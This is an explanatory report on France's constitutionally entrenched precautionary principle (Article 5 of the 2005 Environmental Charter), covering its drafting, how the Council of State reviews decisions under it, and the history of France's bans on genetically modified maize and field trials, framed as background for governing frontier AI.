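# Constitutional precautionary principles: what they did to emerging technologies, and what that implies for frontier AI

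## What does a constitutional precautionary clause say, and how did France adopt one?

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay proportionate protective measures. The principle grew out of German air-pollution policy around 1970, and governments have since invoked it over chemicals, food and genetically modified crops. It usually appears in ordinary statutes or non-binding international declarations. A few legal systems have entrenched it by placing it in a constitution or treaty that ordinary legislation cannot override. France did so in 2005 by giving constitutional rank to a ten-article Environmental Charter, whose Article 5 is the precautionary clause. The clause's record bears on whether a similar rule could govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), whose gravest possible harms nobody can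 yet measure.

### The wording of Article 5

Article 5 applies only where damage to the environment could be serious and irreversible but science cannot yet establish whether it will occur. Public authorities, each within its own remit, must then organise a risk assessment and adopt provisional and proportionate measures to prevent the damage.

The clause covers uncertain damage. The Constitutional Council's official English translation, *Charter for the Environment*, uses "unpredictable", but the French word is *incertaine*, uncertain. The drafters meant a harm that people can already describe but that science can neither confirm nor rule out, whereas nobody can foresee an unpredictable harm. Kosciusko-Morizet (2004), rapporteur of the National Assembly's law committee, held in *Projet de loi constitutionnelle (N° 992) relatif à la Charte de l'environnement* that the risk must be plausible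 and that authorities must be able to point to data justifying a serious doubt. They must establish that there is a scientific argument, but they need not settle it. Ten years later a Senate rapporteur, Gélard (2014), added in *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à modifier la Charte de l'environnement* that a merely hypothetical risk is not enough and that ignorance alone cannot trigger the clause.

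The damage must be both serious and irreversible. Serious but reversible damage falls under Article 4, which obliges people to contribute to repairing the damage they cause.

The clause applies to threats to the environment, so a threat to human health alone does not count. Kosciusko-Morizet gave asbestos, compulsory vaccination and hospital infections as examples of what it excludes, and thought the controversy over electromagnetic waves would probably be excluded too. A modified organism that threatened both biodiversity and health would be covered because of the threat to biodiversity. The courts later blurred this boundary.

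The duty in Article 5 binds public authorities within their remits, which means the state, local councils and independent regulators with rule-making power. It places no direct duty on companies, though they must obey any measures an authority adopts. A committee amendment added the words about remits. Local councils had feared a general obligation to take precautions against everything, and the amendment made clear that the clause gives authorities no new powers.

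*Risk assessment* covers research to reduce the uncertainty and monitoring after a decision. The government's bill put protective measures first and assessment second. The law committee reversed the order to stress that research is how uncertainty is resolved, although it expected the two to happen at the same time.

The clause calls for provisional and proportionate measures. A provisional measure has no set expiry date and lasts until research lifts the doubt. Several experts who testified would have preferred the word "revisable". Gélard takes proportionality to require a reasonable cost and a weighing of costs against benefits, and his examples of measures range from prior authorisation and containment to a temporary ban. The bill's aim was to "avoid" the damage, but the final text says "ward off" (*parer à*). Kosciusko-Morizet had suggested this softer verb because nobody can guarantee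 the outcome of a measure taken in ignorance.

Kosciusko-Morizet compared this structure to Article 16 of the French Constitution, which sets out when the president may assume emergency powers. On that reading, precaution is an exceptional regime that applies only under strict conditions. The ordinary regime is prevention, the duty to avert or limit harms whose cause and likelihood are already known. Article 3 of the Charter imposes this duty on everyone, including companies, under conditions that Parliament sets.

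*Projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à la Charte de l'environnement* (Bizet 2004), a report for the Senate's economic affairs committee, gives an example of prevention and one of precaution. Nitrate pollution of water is a matter for prevention, because the mechanism and the damage are established. Genetically modified organisms call for precaution, case by case, because it is uncertain whether they pose a risk at all. Gélard notes that once research confirms a risk, it moves from the precautionary regime to the preventive one, which is more demanding.

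### From Rio to the Constitution

Article 5 has two main precursors. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) gave the precautionary principle its best-known international wording. In 1995 France put a version into statute with the Barnier law, named after the environment minister Michel Barnier and now part of the Environment Code.

| | Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Barnier law (1995) | Article 5 (2005) |
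|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | serious *or* irreversible | serious *and* irreversible | serious *and* irreversible |
| Who must act | states, according to their capabilities | not specified | public authorities, within their remits |
| What the text requires | no postponing of measures for lack of full certainty | no delay to effective and proportionate measures | risk assessment, plus provisional and proportionate measures |
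| Cost | "cost-effective" measures | "economically acceptable cost" | no mention |
| Force | non-binding declaration | statute | constitutional |

The 1995 law had little effect. It applied only within the framework of other laws that were to define its scope, and Bizet observed that Parliament never passed one to define the principle. Courts therefore treated precaution as a side issue in disputes decided on other rules. Kosciusko-Morizet also blamed the drafting. The law did not specify who had to act, and it referred to measures to "prevent" a risk, which made precaution easy to confuse with prevention. In 2001, opponents of a law extending the time limit for abortion from ten to twelve weeks argued that it breached the precautionary principle. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, answered that the principle was not an objective of constitutional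 value.

By then President Jacques Chirac had proposed an environmental charter, in a speech at Orléans in May 2001. Dadomo recounts in *The Greening of the French Constitution* that the charter became a promise of Chirac's 2002 re-election campaign. A commission under the palaeoanthropologist Yves Coppens began work in June 2002. The government sent a questionnaire to 55,000 people and organisations in the regions, of whom 11,000 replied, and held fourteen regional meetings with about 8,000 participants.

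Precaution was one of the two subjects on which the Coppens commission could not agree. It adopted a text unanimously in March 2003, but several environmentalist members had missed the vote and objected, so it met again and produced a draft with alternative versions of two articles. One version of the precaution article required consequences that were serious *and* hard to reverse. The other, which the environmentalists favoured, required consequences that were serious *or* irreversible, and also obliged the authorities to run a research programme. The government chose "and". Many of the witnesses Kosciusko-Morizet heard wanted "or", including Geneviève Viney, a law professor who had co-written the official 1999 report on the principle, but Kosciusko-Morizet kept "and", partly because so many people were alarmed by the prospect of a constitutional clause. This concession to opponents left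 Article 5 with a higher threshold than the Rio Declaration.

The opposition came mainly from scientists and business. France's Academy of Sciences opposed giving the principle constitutional status in March 2003. That month the cancer specialist Maurice Tubiana warned a conference that the clause would bring cascades of lawsuits and could paralyse the courts. Bizet's witnesses feared that officials would do nothing in order to avoid blame, that the public would demand zero risk, and that research would suffer.

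Supporters acknowledged that people were already misusing the idea. Kosciusko-Morizet pointed out that people invoked precaution in public debate over the Mont Blanc tunnel fire and industrial pollution, which were clearly failures of prevention. The Academy thought a constitutional text would lead to more misuse, while Kosciusko-Morizet thought only a strict constitutional definition could limit it, and expected litigation to fall.

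The deputy Michel Piron proposed an amendment describing the damage as "probable" in the light of scientific knowledge, instead of "uncertain", the bill's word. Kosciusko-Morizet replied that probability presupposes a known probability distribution. On this account, nuclear accidents belonged to prevention because they had a known distribution, while the greenhouse effect still lacked one in 2004. Piron's wording would have turned Article 5 into a second prevention clause, and he withdrew it.

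The Charter's omission of the phrase about cost caused separate worry, notably at the utility company Veolia Environnement, because it looked like a decision that cost no longer mattered. Kosciusko-Morizet answered that proportionality already includes cost, and that Article 6 of the Charter requires public policies to reconcile environmental protection with economic development and social progress. That is a fair reading of the text, but the Charter left the weighing of costs to interpretation, whereas the 1995 law had stated it explicitly.

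Both chambers approved the bill in 2004. On 28 February 2005 they met as the Congress at Versailles and adopted it by 531 votes to 23, with 111 abstentions, according to Capitani (2005) in *La Charte de l'environnement, un leurre constitutionnel ?*. Chirac promulgated it the next day. Article 5 remains in force, but Cittone (2026) reports in *Marine Le Pen, David Lisnard et Bruno Retailleau* that these three candidates in the 2027 presidential election want to remove the principle.

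### Who applies the clause

The Constitutional Council reviews statutes, either before promulgation or on referral from a court. The administrative courts review decrees, permits and other acts of the executive. The highest of these courts is the Council of State, which also advises the government on bills. Most of the case law comes from the administrative courts because Article 5 binds public authorities. When they review the substance of a decision, they generally annul it only if the authority's assessment was plainly unreasonable. When a decree merely carries out a statute, the Council of State will not itself strike down the statute, so a challenger has to get the question to the Constitutional Council.

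Expert agencies, rather than either court, carry out the scientific assessments. The main one is ANSES, which assesses food, environmental and workplace health risks and also authorises pesticides. Members of the Coppens commission had suggested a single high authority to arbitrate environmental controversies. Lawyers liked the idea more than scientists did. Gérard Mégie, then head of the national research centre CNRS, doubted that anyone could assemble in advance the right specialists for every possible problem. Parliament left assessment to specialised bodies.

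### What constitutional rank adds

The precautionary principle was already in French statute law and in the European Union's founding treaties. In the brochure *La Charte de l'environnement*, the French government said it expected constitutional rank to give the tools of environmental policy a firmer legal basis. The change had four legal effects.

- Parliament itself became subject to the principle. The answer the Constitutional Council gave in 2001 was no longer available, and in 2008 it confirmed that every right and duty in the Charter has constitutional value.
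- Article 5 applies directly, with no need for an implementing law, which removed the main defect of the 1995 text.
- It reaches every field of law. Gélard's example is a 2010 ruling in which the Council of State held that officials must take precaution into account when they grant building permits for mobile phone masts, a matter of planning law.
- Ordinary legislation cannot repeal it. A revision that starts in Parliament needs a referendum, and one that the government proposes needs either a referendum or three-fifths of the votes cast in the Congress.

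The Charter created no new criminal offence and no special regime of liability. Kosciusko-Morizet stressed this to reassure officials and mayors who feared prosecution.

### How to judge the results

Article 5 prescribes a procedure and leaves the result open, so neither a ban nor a permit shows whether the clause has worked. That depends on how the authority reached its decision and what it did afterwards.

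An outcome is *proportionate* if the authorities assessed the risk, kept the measure limited and open to review, and revised it when new evidence came in. Such a measure can still be a false alarm, meaning a restriction on something harmless, because the authorities had to act before they knew whether the harm was real.

*Paralysis* means that, because of the clause, a technology is blocked or abandoned without a risk assessment, or stays blocked after the evidence no longer supports the block. It is hard to prove that the clause was the cause. Gélard worried less about judges than about officials who misread precaution as a duty to abstain and drop a project before anyone has studied it, and such decisions leave little trace in the case law.

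The clause may also have *changed nothing*, if the authorities would have decided the same way under the 1995 law, European rules or political pressure. This is difficult to rule out in France, where all three influenced decisions before 2005 and still do.

A measure can change category over time. A suspension that follows a proper assessment is proportionate when an authority adopts it, but becomes paralysis if the authority keeps it after new studies have removed the reason for it.

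## How do French courts test a decision against Article 5?

A resident who opposes a power line or a phone mast in France can ask an administrative court to annul the permit, and since 2005 can argue that the permit breaches Article 5 of the Charter. Before that argument could succeed, judges had to decide whether the Charter bound officials without further legislation, and how closely a court should examine the way officials handle uncertain science. The Council of State settled the first question in 2008 and its method of review in 2013.

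### How the Charter came to bind officials

The 2008 case concerned public participation rather than precaution. The lakeside town of Annecy challenged a decree of 1 August 2006 on mountain lakes because it lowered the protection that coastal law provided, according to InforMEA's *Commune d'Annecy* (2008), an abstract in a database of environmental law. The decree also set out how officials would inform and consult the public. Article 7 of the Charter gives everyone a right to take part in public decisions that affect the environment, on conditions that a statute must define, but Parliament had defined none for this purpose. The Council of State (2008) annulled the decree because the government had no power to define those conditions itself.

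In reaching that result, the court adopted the Constitutional Council's formula from its ruling on the GMO law that June, which held that the whole Charter has constitutional value and binds public authorities. Yann Aguila, the judge who advised the court on the case, had thought the point needed little discussion. In *La valeur constitutionnelle de la Charte de l'environnement* (2008), he pointed out that the Charter was a constitutional law, not a declaration or recommendation, and that nobody asks whether a litigant may rely on a law in court.

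Article 5 applies directly. According to a ministerial answer that the National Assembly published, the other articles set objectives for Parliament to carry out.

Article 5 requires officials to act but does not oblige them to give up a project. Gélard calls the clause a rule of procedure and an obligation of means, so authorities answer for their efforts and not for the result. He accepts that an assessment can lead the authority to give up a project, though generally only after a trial. Courts had already read the 1995 Barnier law in much the same way. They checked the administration's procedure and reviewed the substance only for manifest error, meaning a plainly unreasonable assessment. Giving the principle constitutional rank did not change that standard.

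### The Stop THT test

The leading case concerned the Cotentin-Maine line, a 400,000-volt overhead power line in north-western France. On 25 June 2010 the minister for ecology and energy declared the line to be of public utility, which allows the builder to impose rights of way on private land. The association Stop THT (*très haute tension*, very high voltage), several local councils, Green party groups and an anti-nuclear committee asked the Council of State to annul the declaration. The court heard the challenges together in the Assembly, its most senior judicial formation.

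The Council of State (2013) held that the state cannot lawfully declare a project to be of public utility if the project breaches the precautionary principle. A legal note from the regional environment directorate DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2018) accordingly treats the principle as directly applicable to such declarations. The court then set out what the authority must do and what a judge will check.

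| | What the authority must do | What the court checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | look for specific evidence that makes a hypothesis of grave harm credible, despite remaining uncertainty | whether the evidence justifies applying the principle |
| Assessment | see that public authorities, or others under their control, assess the risk | whether the assessment procedures really took place |
| Measures | verify that the measures are neither insufficient nor excessive, given the plausibility and gravity of the risk and the value of the project | only whether the choice contains a manifest error |

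Scrutiny weakens from the top of the table to the bottom. The court decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough for Article 5 to apply, but gives the authority wide latitude in choosing precautions. That choice also depends on the project's value, so the same risk could justify lighter precautions for essential infrastructure than for a dispensable project. Because precautions must not be excessive, both developers and opponents can use the test.

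### What the court found

The opponents argued that the line's magnetic field would raise the risk of leukaemia in children living nearby. The court noted that nobody had demonstrated a causal link, but several studies, despite their limitations, had consistently found a statistically significant correlation above a threshold of 0.3 to 0.4 microtesla. Homes within about a hundred metres of a 400,000-volt line are exposed to fields in that range. The court held that this made the hypothesis plausible enough for the precautionary principle to apply. It dismissed the other risks that the opponents raised, because they had not given specific enough evidence for them.

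The challengers lost on assessment. The project's impact study did not have to list every publication on the subject. It gave a complete and objective account of current knowledge, distinguished brief from permanent exposure, and reported the correlations. Nobody could yet map the exact field along the route, so the study gave the levels usually found at various distances from such a line. Assessment was also due to continue after construction. Independent accredited bodies would measure the fields under a 2009 statute, and the grid company had planned its own measurements and medical follow-up of the population.

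The court concluded that the precautionary measures were not manifestly insufficient. The company had informed the public of the potential risk and chosen a route that kept the number of nearby homes low and avoided establishments housing people particularly exposed to the risk. It had also committed to buying homes less than a hundred metres from the line, roughly the distance at which the studies found the correlation. The opponents wanted the state to postpone the line or bury part of it. The court weighed this against the line's purpose, which was to reduce the danger of overload and voltage collapse on the grid, a danger that the new Flamanville 3 nuclear reactor would increase.

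The court then applied a test from the ordinary law of public works. Under this test, a project loses its public utility if the harm to private property, the financial cost and the social drawbacks are excessive compared with its benefits. The court held that the potential risk remaining after precautions is a social drawback. Any inconvenience the precautions cause also counts against the project, and their price is included in its cost. The court found nothing excessive. Article 5 does not mention cost, but this test let the court consider it. The court also quoted the 1995 definition, which includes the phrase "economically acceptable cost", alongside Article 5, and rejected the claim under both texts at once.

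The authorities' response was fairly proportionate. They had the risk studied, adopted limited measures and arranged for monitoring. It is harder to say how much of this was due to Article 5. A 1970 decree already required an impact study, and the Environment Code already required the study to cover effects on health. The 2009 statute required part of the monitoring. The company finalized its offer to buy homes after the public inquiry, in response to comments made there. An opponent of the line could reasonably conclude that the inquiry achieved more than the Constitution did.

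The court's ruling on partial burial shows how much latitude the authority has. The company explained in its impact study why it preferred an overhead line to one buried along its whole length. It had never considered burying only part of the line, and the court held that the study could lawfully leave that option out. The opponents then proposed partial burial as an alternative precaution. The judges did not have to compare it with the chosen measures, because by that point they were asking only whether those measures were manifestly insufficient. They also judged the health file by what scientists knew in June 2010, when the minister signed, although they ruled almost three years later.

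### Limits on the clause

Article 5 applies only within a certain range of evidence, and uncertainty alone falls below it. In a case about a phone mast, a lower court had accepted that a mayor could refuse permission because the risks were uncertain, particularly in view of the minimum distances that several neighbouring countries had adopted. The Council of State (2012) faulted the lower court for not looking for specific evidence that could justify a refusal. The risk can be uncertain, but there must be some evidence of it. The leukaemia studies met the same threshold a year later, and it applies both to officials who want to restrict a technology and to opponents who want to stop one.

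Established risks fall under prevention, and the Constitutional Council placed neonicotinoid insecticides in that category when it reviewed statutes in 2020 and 2025. Article 5 covers risks that have some evidence behind them but are not established, such as those suggested by a repeated correlation that nobody has been able to explain. Sainteny (2021), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, argues that people often confuse precaution with prevention or emergency preparedness, and then invoke it to defend or attack unrelated decisions.

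The courts have read Article 5 more broadly than its text only for health. Direct risks to health fall outside the article, as Gélard's report confirms, but in Stop THT the Council of State also applied it to environmental harm that could seriously damage health, without requiring that the harm be irreversible. The court quoted Article 1 of the Charter, the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health, just before Article 5, but did not explain how the two combine.

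These positions are consistent if the harm has to reach people through their surroundings. Hospital infections then fall outside Article 5, while the magnetic field around a power line falls within it, although Kosciusko-Morizet had expected electromagnetic waves to be excluded. But the distinction is thin. The court never identified any damage the field would do to the environment apart from its possible effects on residents, so in practice the second route covers almost any serious health risk that people face where they live.

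Article 5 is not addressed to private companies, but a court can reach them through the permits they need. A private-law company was building the Cotentin-Maine line, and the judges examined the line's route, the monitoring plan and the company's offers to homeowners because the minister had approved the project. If a company needs no permit, an opponent has no such decision to challenge and would have to press an authority to use its existing powers. The Council of State held in the October 2011 mast cases that precaution does not allow a public authority to exceed its remit, according to a ministerial answer published by the National Assembly.

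Other articles of the Charter do bind companies. In 2011 the Constitutional Council derived a duty of vigilance from Articles 1 and 2. This duty obliges every person to watch for environmental harm their activity might cause.

### Can an individual use Article 5 against a statute?

Before a bill becomes law, members of Parliament can refer it to the Constitutional Council and argue that it breaches Article 5. In its 2008 ruling on the GMO law, the Council considered such an argument on its merits and rejected it. Individuals cannot use that procedure, but since 2010 a party to a court case has been able to challenge a statute that applies to the case by raising a priority question of constitutionality. The Council of State or the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal matters, decides whether to send the question to the Constitutional Council. The party must show that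 the statute infringes a right or freedom that the Constitution guarantees, and it is not obvious that Article 5's duty on public authorities to assess risks gives anyone such a right.

In 2013, the Constitutional Council could have decided whether Article 5 creates a right or freedom, when an energy company challenged the ban on hydraulic fracturing. The company argued that a permanent ban without any risk assessment itself breached Article 5. In *Decision no. 2013-346 QPC of 11 October 2013* (2013), the Council held that Article 6 of the Charter, on sustainable development, creates no right or freedom, so nobody can rely on it alone in this procedure. It did not say the same of Article 5. It called the company's argument "in any case inoperative", meaning that the argument could not affect the outcome whether or not Article 5 creates a right or freedom.

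Gélard reads the decision as an admission that litigants can invoke Article 5 in this way. The contrast with Article 6 gives his reading some support, but courts use the words "in any case" to avoid committing themselves. The Council has not settled the question since. In the Constitutional Council's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2025), Council member Alain Juppé reviews twenty years of the Charter. He lists Articles 1 to 4 and 7 as provisions that litigants can use against a statute in force, and Articles 6 and 8 as provisions that they cannot, but includes Article 5 in neither list.

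An individual can rely on Article 5 to challenge a permit, a decree or another administrative act. Twenty years after the Charter's adoption, it was still unsettled whether an individual could also use it to challenge a statute already in force, so a careful litigant would base that challenge on Article 1.

### Does light review leave anything of the clause?

Some environmental lawyers think judges have done too little to enforce the Charter. In *Chronique d'un timide éveil*, Fleury and Cohendet (2020) found it extremely shocking that the Constitutional Council had been so inert in applying the Article 1 right, which the French people had solemnly proclaimed. For years, they argue, the Council was reluctant to treat it as a right at all, and when it did begin to review statutes against that right, it checked only whether Parliament's choices were manifestly inadequate.

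The same objection applies to Article 5. An authority that commissions a competent study and adds some mitigation measures will nearly always pass, because the court will not ask whether better measures were available. In Stop THT, opponents proved that there was a credible risk of leukaemia in children, but the power line went ahead with the precautions its builder had already offered. Sainteny also observes that the French wording is restrictive and that Parliament and the courts rarely apply the principle even in that narrow form.

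Not every environmental lawyer was disappointed. Naim-Gesbert's editorial *Le monde de la précaution* (2013) praised Stop THT as a landmark and described precaution as a principle advancing fast and everywhere. This praise is partly justified because the ruling obliges the state to look for credible risks before it approves any project of this type.

The Constitutional Council defends its restraint by pointing to the limits of its role. In a 2012 decision that Fleury and Cohendet quote, it explained that it does not have Parliament's general power of appraisal and cannot substitute its own view of how to protect the environment for Parliament's. Its president, Richard Ferrand, makes the same point in the foreword to the 2025 report. The argument for restraint in the administrative courts is more about competence. Judges cannot determine whether magnetic fields cause leukaemia when epidemiologists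 have not managed to, and a court that chose between rival studies would be doing the work that Article 5 assigns to risk assessment.

That is a good reason for courts not to rule on whether a hazard is real, but a weaker reason for not asking whether the authority compared the obvious alternatives. A judge can tell from the file whether anyone studied partial burial, without knowing any epidemiology. A court could insist on that comparison and still leave the final choice to the minister, which would suit a clause that is supposed to be about procedure.

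Courts can still annul a decision under light review. In August 2013 the Council of State annulled a ministerial order suspending the cultivation of genetically modified maize because it found a manifest error. That ruling removed a restriction, whereas opponents of the Charter had feared that judges would use precaution to block projects. Gélard found no sign that they had. Everyone he interviewed thought the courts had applied the principle with moderation, and the justice ministry told him it had seen no abusive or expansive use.

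The Constitutional Council has since become more demanding, but under Article 1 rather than Article 5. Juppé dates the change to December 2020, when the Council first carried out a proportionality review under Article 1. It now asks whether a limit on the right to a healthy environment serves a constitutional requirement or the general interest, and whether the limit is proportionate to that aim. Fleury and Cohendet saw an awakening earlier in 2020, when the Council made environmental protection an objective of constitutional value. *Conservatisme et pas de côté*, a later annual chronicle of the Council's Charter decisions, still described the Council as unambitious in interpreting the Charter's other provisions.

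## What happened to genetically modified crops in France?

French farmers grew about 22,000 hectares of genetically modified maize in 2007 and almost none from 2008 onwards. Critics of the precautionary clause cite this collapse more often than any other example of paralysis. The maize was MON810, developed by the American company Monsanto to produce its own insecticide against the caterpillars that bore into maize stalks. The EU authorised it for cultivation in 1998, and it is the only GM plant European farmers grow. Most of it is in Spain, where it covers about 114,000 hectares according to Inf'OGM, a French watchdog critical of GMOs.

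The dates do not fit the critics' story very well. The crop spread quickly during the first three seasons after Article 5 took effect in March 2005. French farmers planted only about 500 hectares in 2005, about 5,000 in 2006 and about 20,000 in 2007. In autumn 2007, President Nicolas Sarkozy promised a freeze during the Grenelle de l'environnement, a national negotiation between the state, business, unions and environmental groups. In January 2008 the farmer and activist José Bové went on hunger strike to demand a ban, and in February the agriculture minister imposed one.

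### The 2008 law

Parliament was then debating a general law on GMOs. In May 2008 the National Assembly rejected the bill on a procedural motion, and the prime minister had to convene a joint committee of the two chambers to revive it. Opposition deputies and senators then referred the law to the Constitutional Council. They argued that it breached Article 5 because it required GM growers to keep their distance from other fields only to limit accidental mixing, which protected the neighbours' harvests but not the environment.

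In *Loi relative aux organismes génétiquement modifiés* (2008), decision 2008-564 DC, the Constitutional Council checked whether Parliament had respected the precautionary principle and had adopted measures to make other public authorities respect it. The Council considered the whole scheme, not only the rules on distances. Nobody could release a GMO without prior authorisation, which officials could grant only after an independent assessment. Any use that might endanger the environment had to take place in containment. Officials had to continuously monitor plant health and the unintended effects of farming, and could restrict or suspend a crop if a new risk came to light. The Council held that these measures together satisfied Article 5.

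The Council struck down only two provisions, on an unrelated ground. They let the government decide which information companies could never keep confidential, and the Council thought Parliament should have set the framework for that decision itself.

On this reading, a law may permit a technology whose risks are uncertain if it provides for assessment beforehand, monitoring afterwards and a way to withdraw permission. These requirements are demanding, but they constrain Parliament only modestly, and the EU's 2001 directive on releasing GMOs already required much of this.

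### The High Council for Biotechnologies

The law also created the High Council for Biotechnologies to carry out the assessments. Its scientific committee had specialists in fields from genetic engineering to sociology. Its economic, ethical and social committee included environmental and consumer associations, trade bodies, a deputy, a senator and a member of the national ethics committee (Legifrance, *LOI n° 2008-595 du 25 juin 2008 relative aux organismes génétiquement modifiés*, 2008).

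For an open-field release, the scientific committee gave its opinion first. The other committee then added recommendations and could summon the scientific committee's chair for questioning. The combined opinion had to assess benefits as well as risks and record any disagreement. The High Council could also take up a question on its own initiative, or at the request of a member of Parliament or an approved association.

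The High Council was a serious attempt to put Article 5 into practice through an institution. It separated estimating risks from debating whether they were worth taking, and it included opponents as members. But this separation worked only while members agreed on what counted as a scientific question. In 2016, a dispute over the scientific committee's work on new plant-breeding techniques led several environmental and farming groups to suspend their participation. The government abolished the High Council at the end of 2021. ANSES took over the scientific and socio-economic assessments, the national ethics committee the ethical questions, and the Economic, Social and Environmental Council the public debate.

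### Three bans on MON810 and three annulments

The Council of State annulled all three of the ministerial orders that banned the maize.

| Order | Evidence behind it | Annulment | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | opinion of a temporary committee that preceded the High Council | 28 November 2011 | wrong EU procedure; no proof of urgency or of a manifest, significant risk |
| 16 March 2012 | opinion of the EU's food safety agency | 1 August 2013 | manifest error in reading that opinion |
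| 14 March 2014 | arguments that the EU agency went on to reject | 15 April 2016 | no new evidence based on reliable scientific data |

EU law decided all these cases. Once the EU authorised a crop, farmers could grow it in any member state, and until 2015 a government that objected could act only through emergency measures. France had used the safeguard clause in the 2001 directive, which a state could invoke if it had specific reasons to believe that a GMO posed a risk. In September 2011 the EU Court of Justice held that France should have used the 2003 regulation on GM food and feed instead (Agence Europe, *Court rules on suspension of MON 810 cultivation*, 2011).

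The regulation was harder to satisfy. According to the legal scholar Kalflèche, the court's ruling requires the state to show urgency, inform the European Commission, and demonstrate a situation likely to present a significant risk that manifestly endangers health or the environment.

The Council of State (2011) applied these conditions two months later. The minister had relied only on the temporary committee's opinion, which listed some new findings and some issues worth studying but reported only "interrogations" (questions) about the possible consequences of growing MON810. The court held that questions did not establish an emergency. The minister could not rely on French statutes either, because the EU regulation exhaustively defined when a state could take emergency measures.

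That last point undercut the Constitutional Council's 2008 reasoning. The Council had approved the GMO law partly because officials could suspend a crop if new risks appeared, but a national power of that kind turned out to be unusable for the only GM crop in French fields.

The two sets of rules also have different thresholds for action. Article 5 obliges an authority to act on a risk that is credible but unproven, whereas the regulation lets it act only on a manifest risk. A minister could therefore act as the Charter required and still lose in court. The Council of State had seen this problem, and in 2009 it asked the EU court how much proof a state needed to act as a precaution. The court required new evidence based on reliable scientific data. In 2017, in an Italian dispute over the same maize, it confirmed that a state could not use the precautionary principle to get around the regulation's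 conditions.

The French government decided on a new ban without waiting for new evidence. The day after the 2011 annulment, budget minister Valérie Pécresse told the National Assembly that the president had asked two ministers to find any means of banning MON810 before the next sowing. One was Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, by then environment minister. As rapporteur in 2004, she had insisted that authorities must be able to point to data before they invoke precaution.

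The March 2012 order did cite data. According to a ministerial answer published by the National Assembly, the EU agency's opinion had identified a risk that pests would become resistant to the insecticide and a risk that more butterflies of certain species would die. The 1998 authorisation included no conditions to limit either risk. The Council of State found that the minister had misread the opinion, which did not show a significant risk to the environment.

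Both risks have well-known remedies. Farmers can plant strips of ordinary maize to slow resistance and keep the crop away from butterfly habitats. But the distances French law required protected only other harvests, as the law's opponents had complained in 2008. A proportionate response would have closed that gap, but the government banned the crop.

After the second annulment, the agriculture minister, Stéphane Le Foll, reassured opponents of GMOs that the Council of State did not decide whether to ban them, according to Inf'OGM. He promised a new decision before the next sowing, and the third order appeared in March 2014. A few farmers sowed MON810 that spring anyway. Senator Jean Bizet told his colleagues that the farmers had acted lawfully within a narrow window, but Noisette and Verriere held in *La loi d'interdiction des OGM adoptée par le Parlement* (2014) that the crops were illegal.

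Le Foll was right in practice. In 2008 and again in 2014, the Council of State refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case, and each annulment came too late for that year's crop. Three orders that the Council eventually found unlawful kept MON810 out of French fields for seven seasons in a row. The first lasted four seasons, the second lasted two, and the third covered the 2014 sowing, after which a statute took over.

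### Parliament's own ban

The short statute's operative sentence, in the Senate's *Proposition de loi relative à l'interdiction de la mise en culture* (2014), prohibits the cultivation of any GM maize variety, with no end date. An earlier Senate report described the aim as filling the legal gap left by the annulments, at a time when the Commission might authorise a second GM maize. The Senate passed the bill on 5 May 2014 by 172 votes to 147.

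The ban's supporters disagreed about the reason for it. The National Assembly's report on the bill referred to "proven" risks, which would make the ban a matter of prevention rather than precaution, although the Council of State had found nine months earlier that the evidence did not establish even a significant risk. Chantal Jouanno, a former environment minister who backed the ban in the Senate, cited remaining environmental uncertainties and the crop's lack of demonstrated economic value. The economic argument concerns farm policy, which Article 5 does not cover.

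The opponents of the ban now invoked the precautionary clause themselves. The 65 deputies and 81 senators who referred the law to the Constitutional Council came mostly from the centre-right UMP, Chirac's own party. They argued that Article 5 allows only provisional and proportionate measures, and that this ban was general and permanent. On 28 May 2014 the Council rejected the argument. According to InforMEA's summary, the ban had no time limit, so an objection based on the precautionary principle was irrelevant. The Council also declined to examine whether the ban complied with EU law, a question it has left to the ordinary courts since 1975.

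Noisette and Verriere thought this sound, because a law that does not rely on precaution need not meet its conditions. *Comment concilier principe de précaution et compétitivité* (2016), from the industry think tank La Fabrique de l'industrie, gives another reason, that Parliament is not a "public authority" under Article 5. That is hard to reconcile with the 2008 decision, in which the Council checked whether Parliament had respected the principle. The reason based on duration is safer, but it has an odd effect. Parliament avoided review under Article 5 by banning GM maize permanently, whereas a two-year suspension pending research would have been open to it.

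In 2015 a new EU directive let member states exclude a GM crop from their territory for reasons such as agricultural policy or land use, without proving any risk. France applied, and in March 2016 the Commission removed France from the area where farmers could grow MON810. The Council of State annulled the third order a few weeks later. Inf'OGM (2016) doubted that the ruling would bring GM crops back, and they did not return.

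### Field trials and the Colmar vines

Field trials are a fairer test of the clause than commercial planting, since Article 5 directs authorities to resolve uncertainty through research. France's open-field trials had almost disappeared by the early 2010s. The last, a plot of GM poplars near Orléans, closed in 2013.

The decline began well before the Charter. Applications for new trials across the EU fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001, according to the European Commission. In 1999 France and several other governments announced that they would block new GM authorisations. The freeze lasted until 2004 and left companies little reason to test plants they could not sell.

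Activists made the remaining trials hard to run. They had been tearing up GM plots since the late 1990s, and in 2003 they organised as the Faucheurs volontaires, or voluntary reapers. The 2008 law created a specific offence of destroying an authorised GM crop, punishable by up to two years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or three years and €150,000 for a research plot. The Constitutional Council upheld these penalties, citing the repeated destruction of crops and acknowledging that the law's public register, which gave the location of every plot, made further attacks more likely.

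One of those attacks led to the ruling that critics of precaution quote most. In 2010 activists destroyed 70 vine rootstocks in Alsace that belonged to INRA, the national institute for agricultural research. INRA had genetically modified the rootstocks to find a remedy for fanleaf, an incurable vine disease. It was also using the plot to study how GM plants affect life in the soil, the kind of research the precautionary principle calls for.

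On 14 May 2014 the appeal court at Colmar acquitted 54 people of destroying the field trial. The judges held that the ministry's permit for the trial was unlawful, because officials had made a manifest error about the risks of growing GM plants in an open field without containment. The offence covers only the destruction of authorised crops, so without a valid permit there was no offence. Gélard read the ruling as an implicit application of the precautionary principle. INRA's president said the ruling could paralyse all public research on GMOs. In the following weeks, reports in both the Senate and the National Assembly cited the case to introduce the argument that precaution was holding back innovation.

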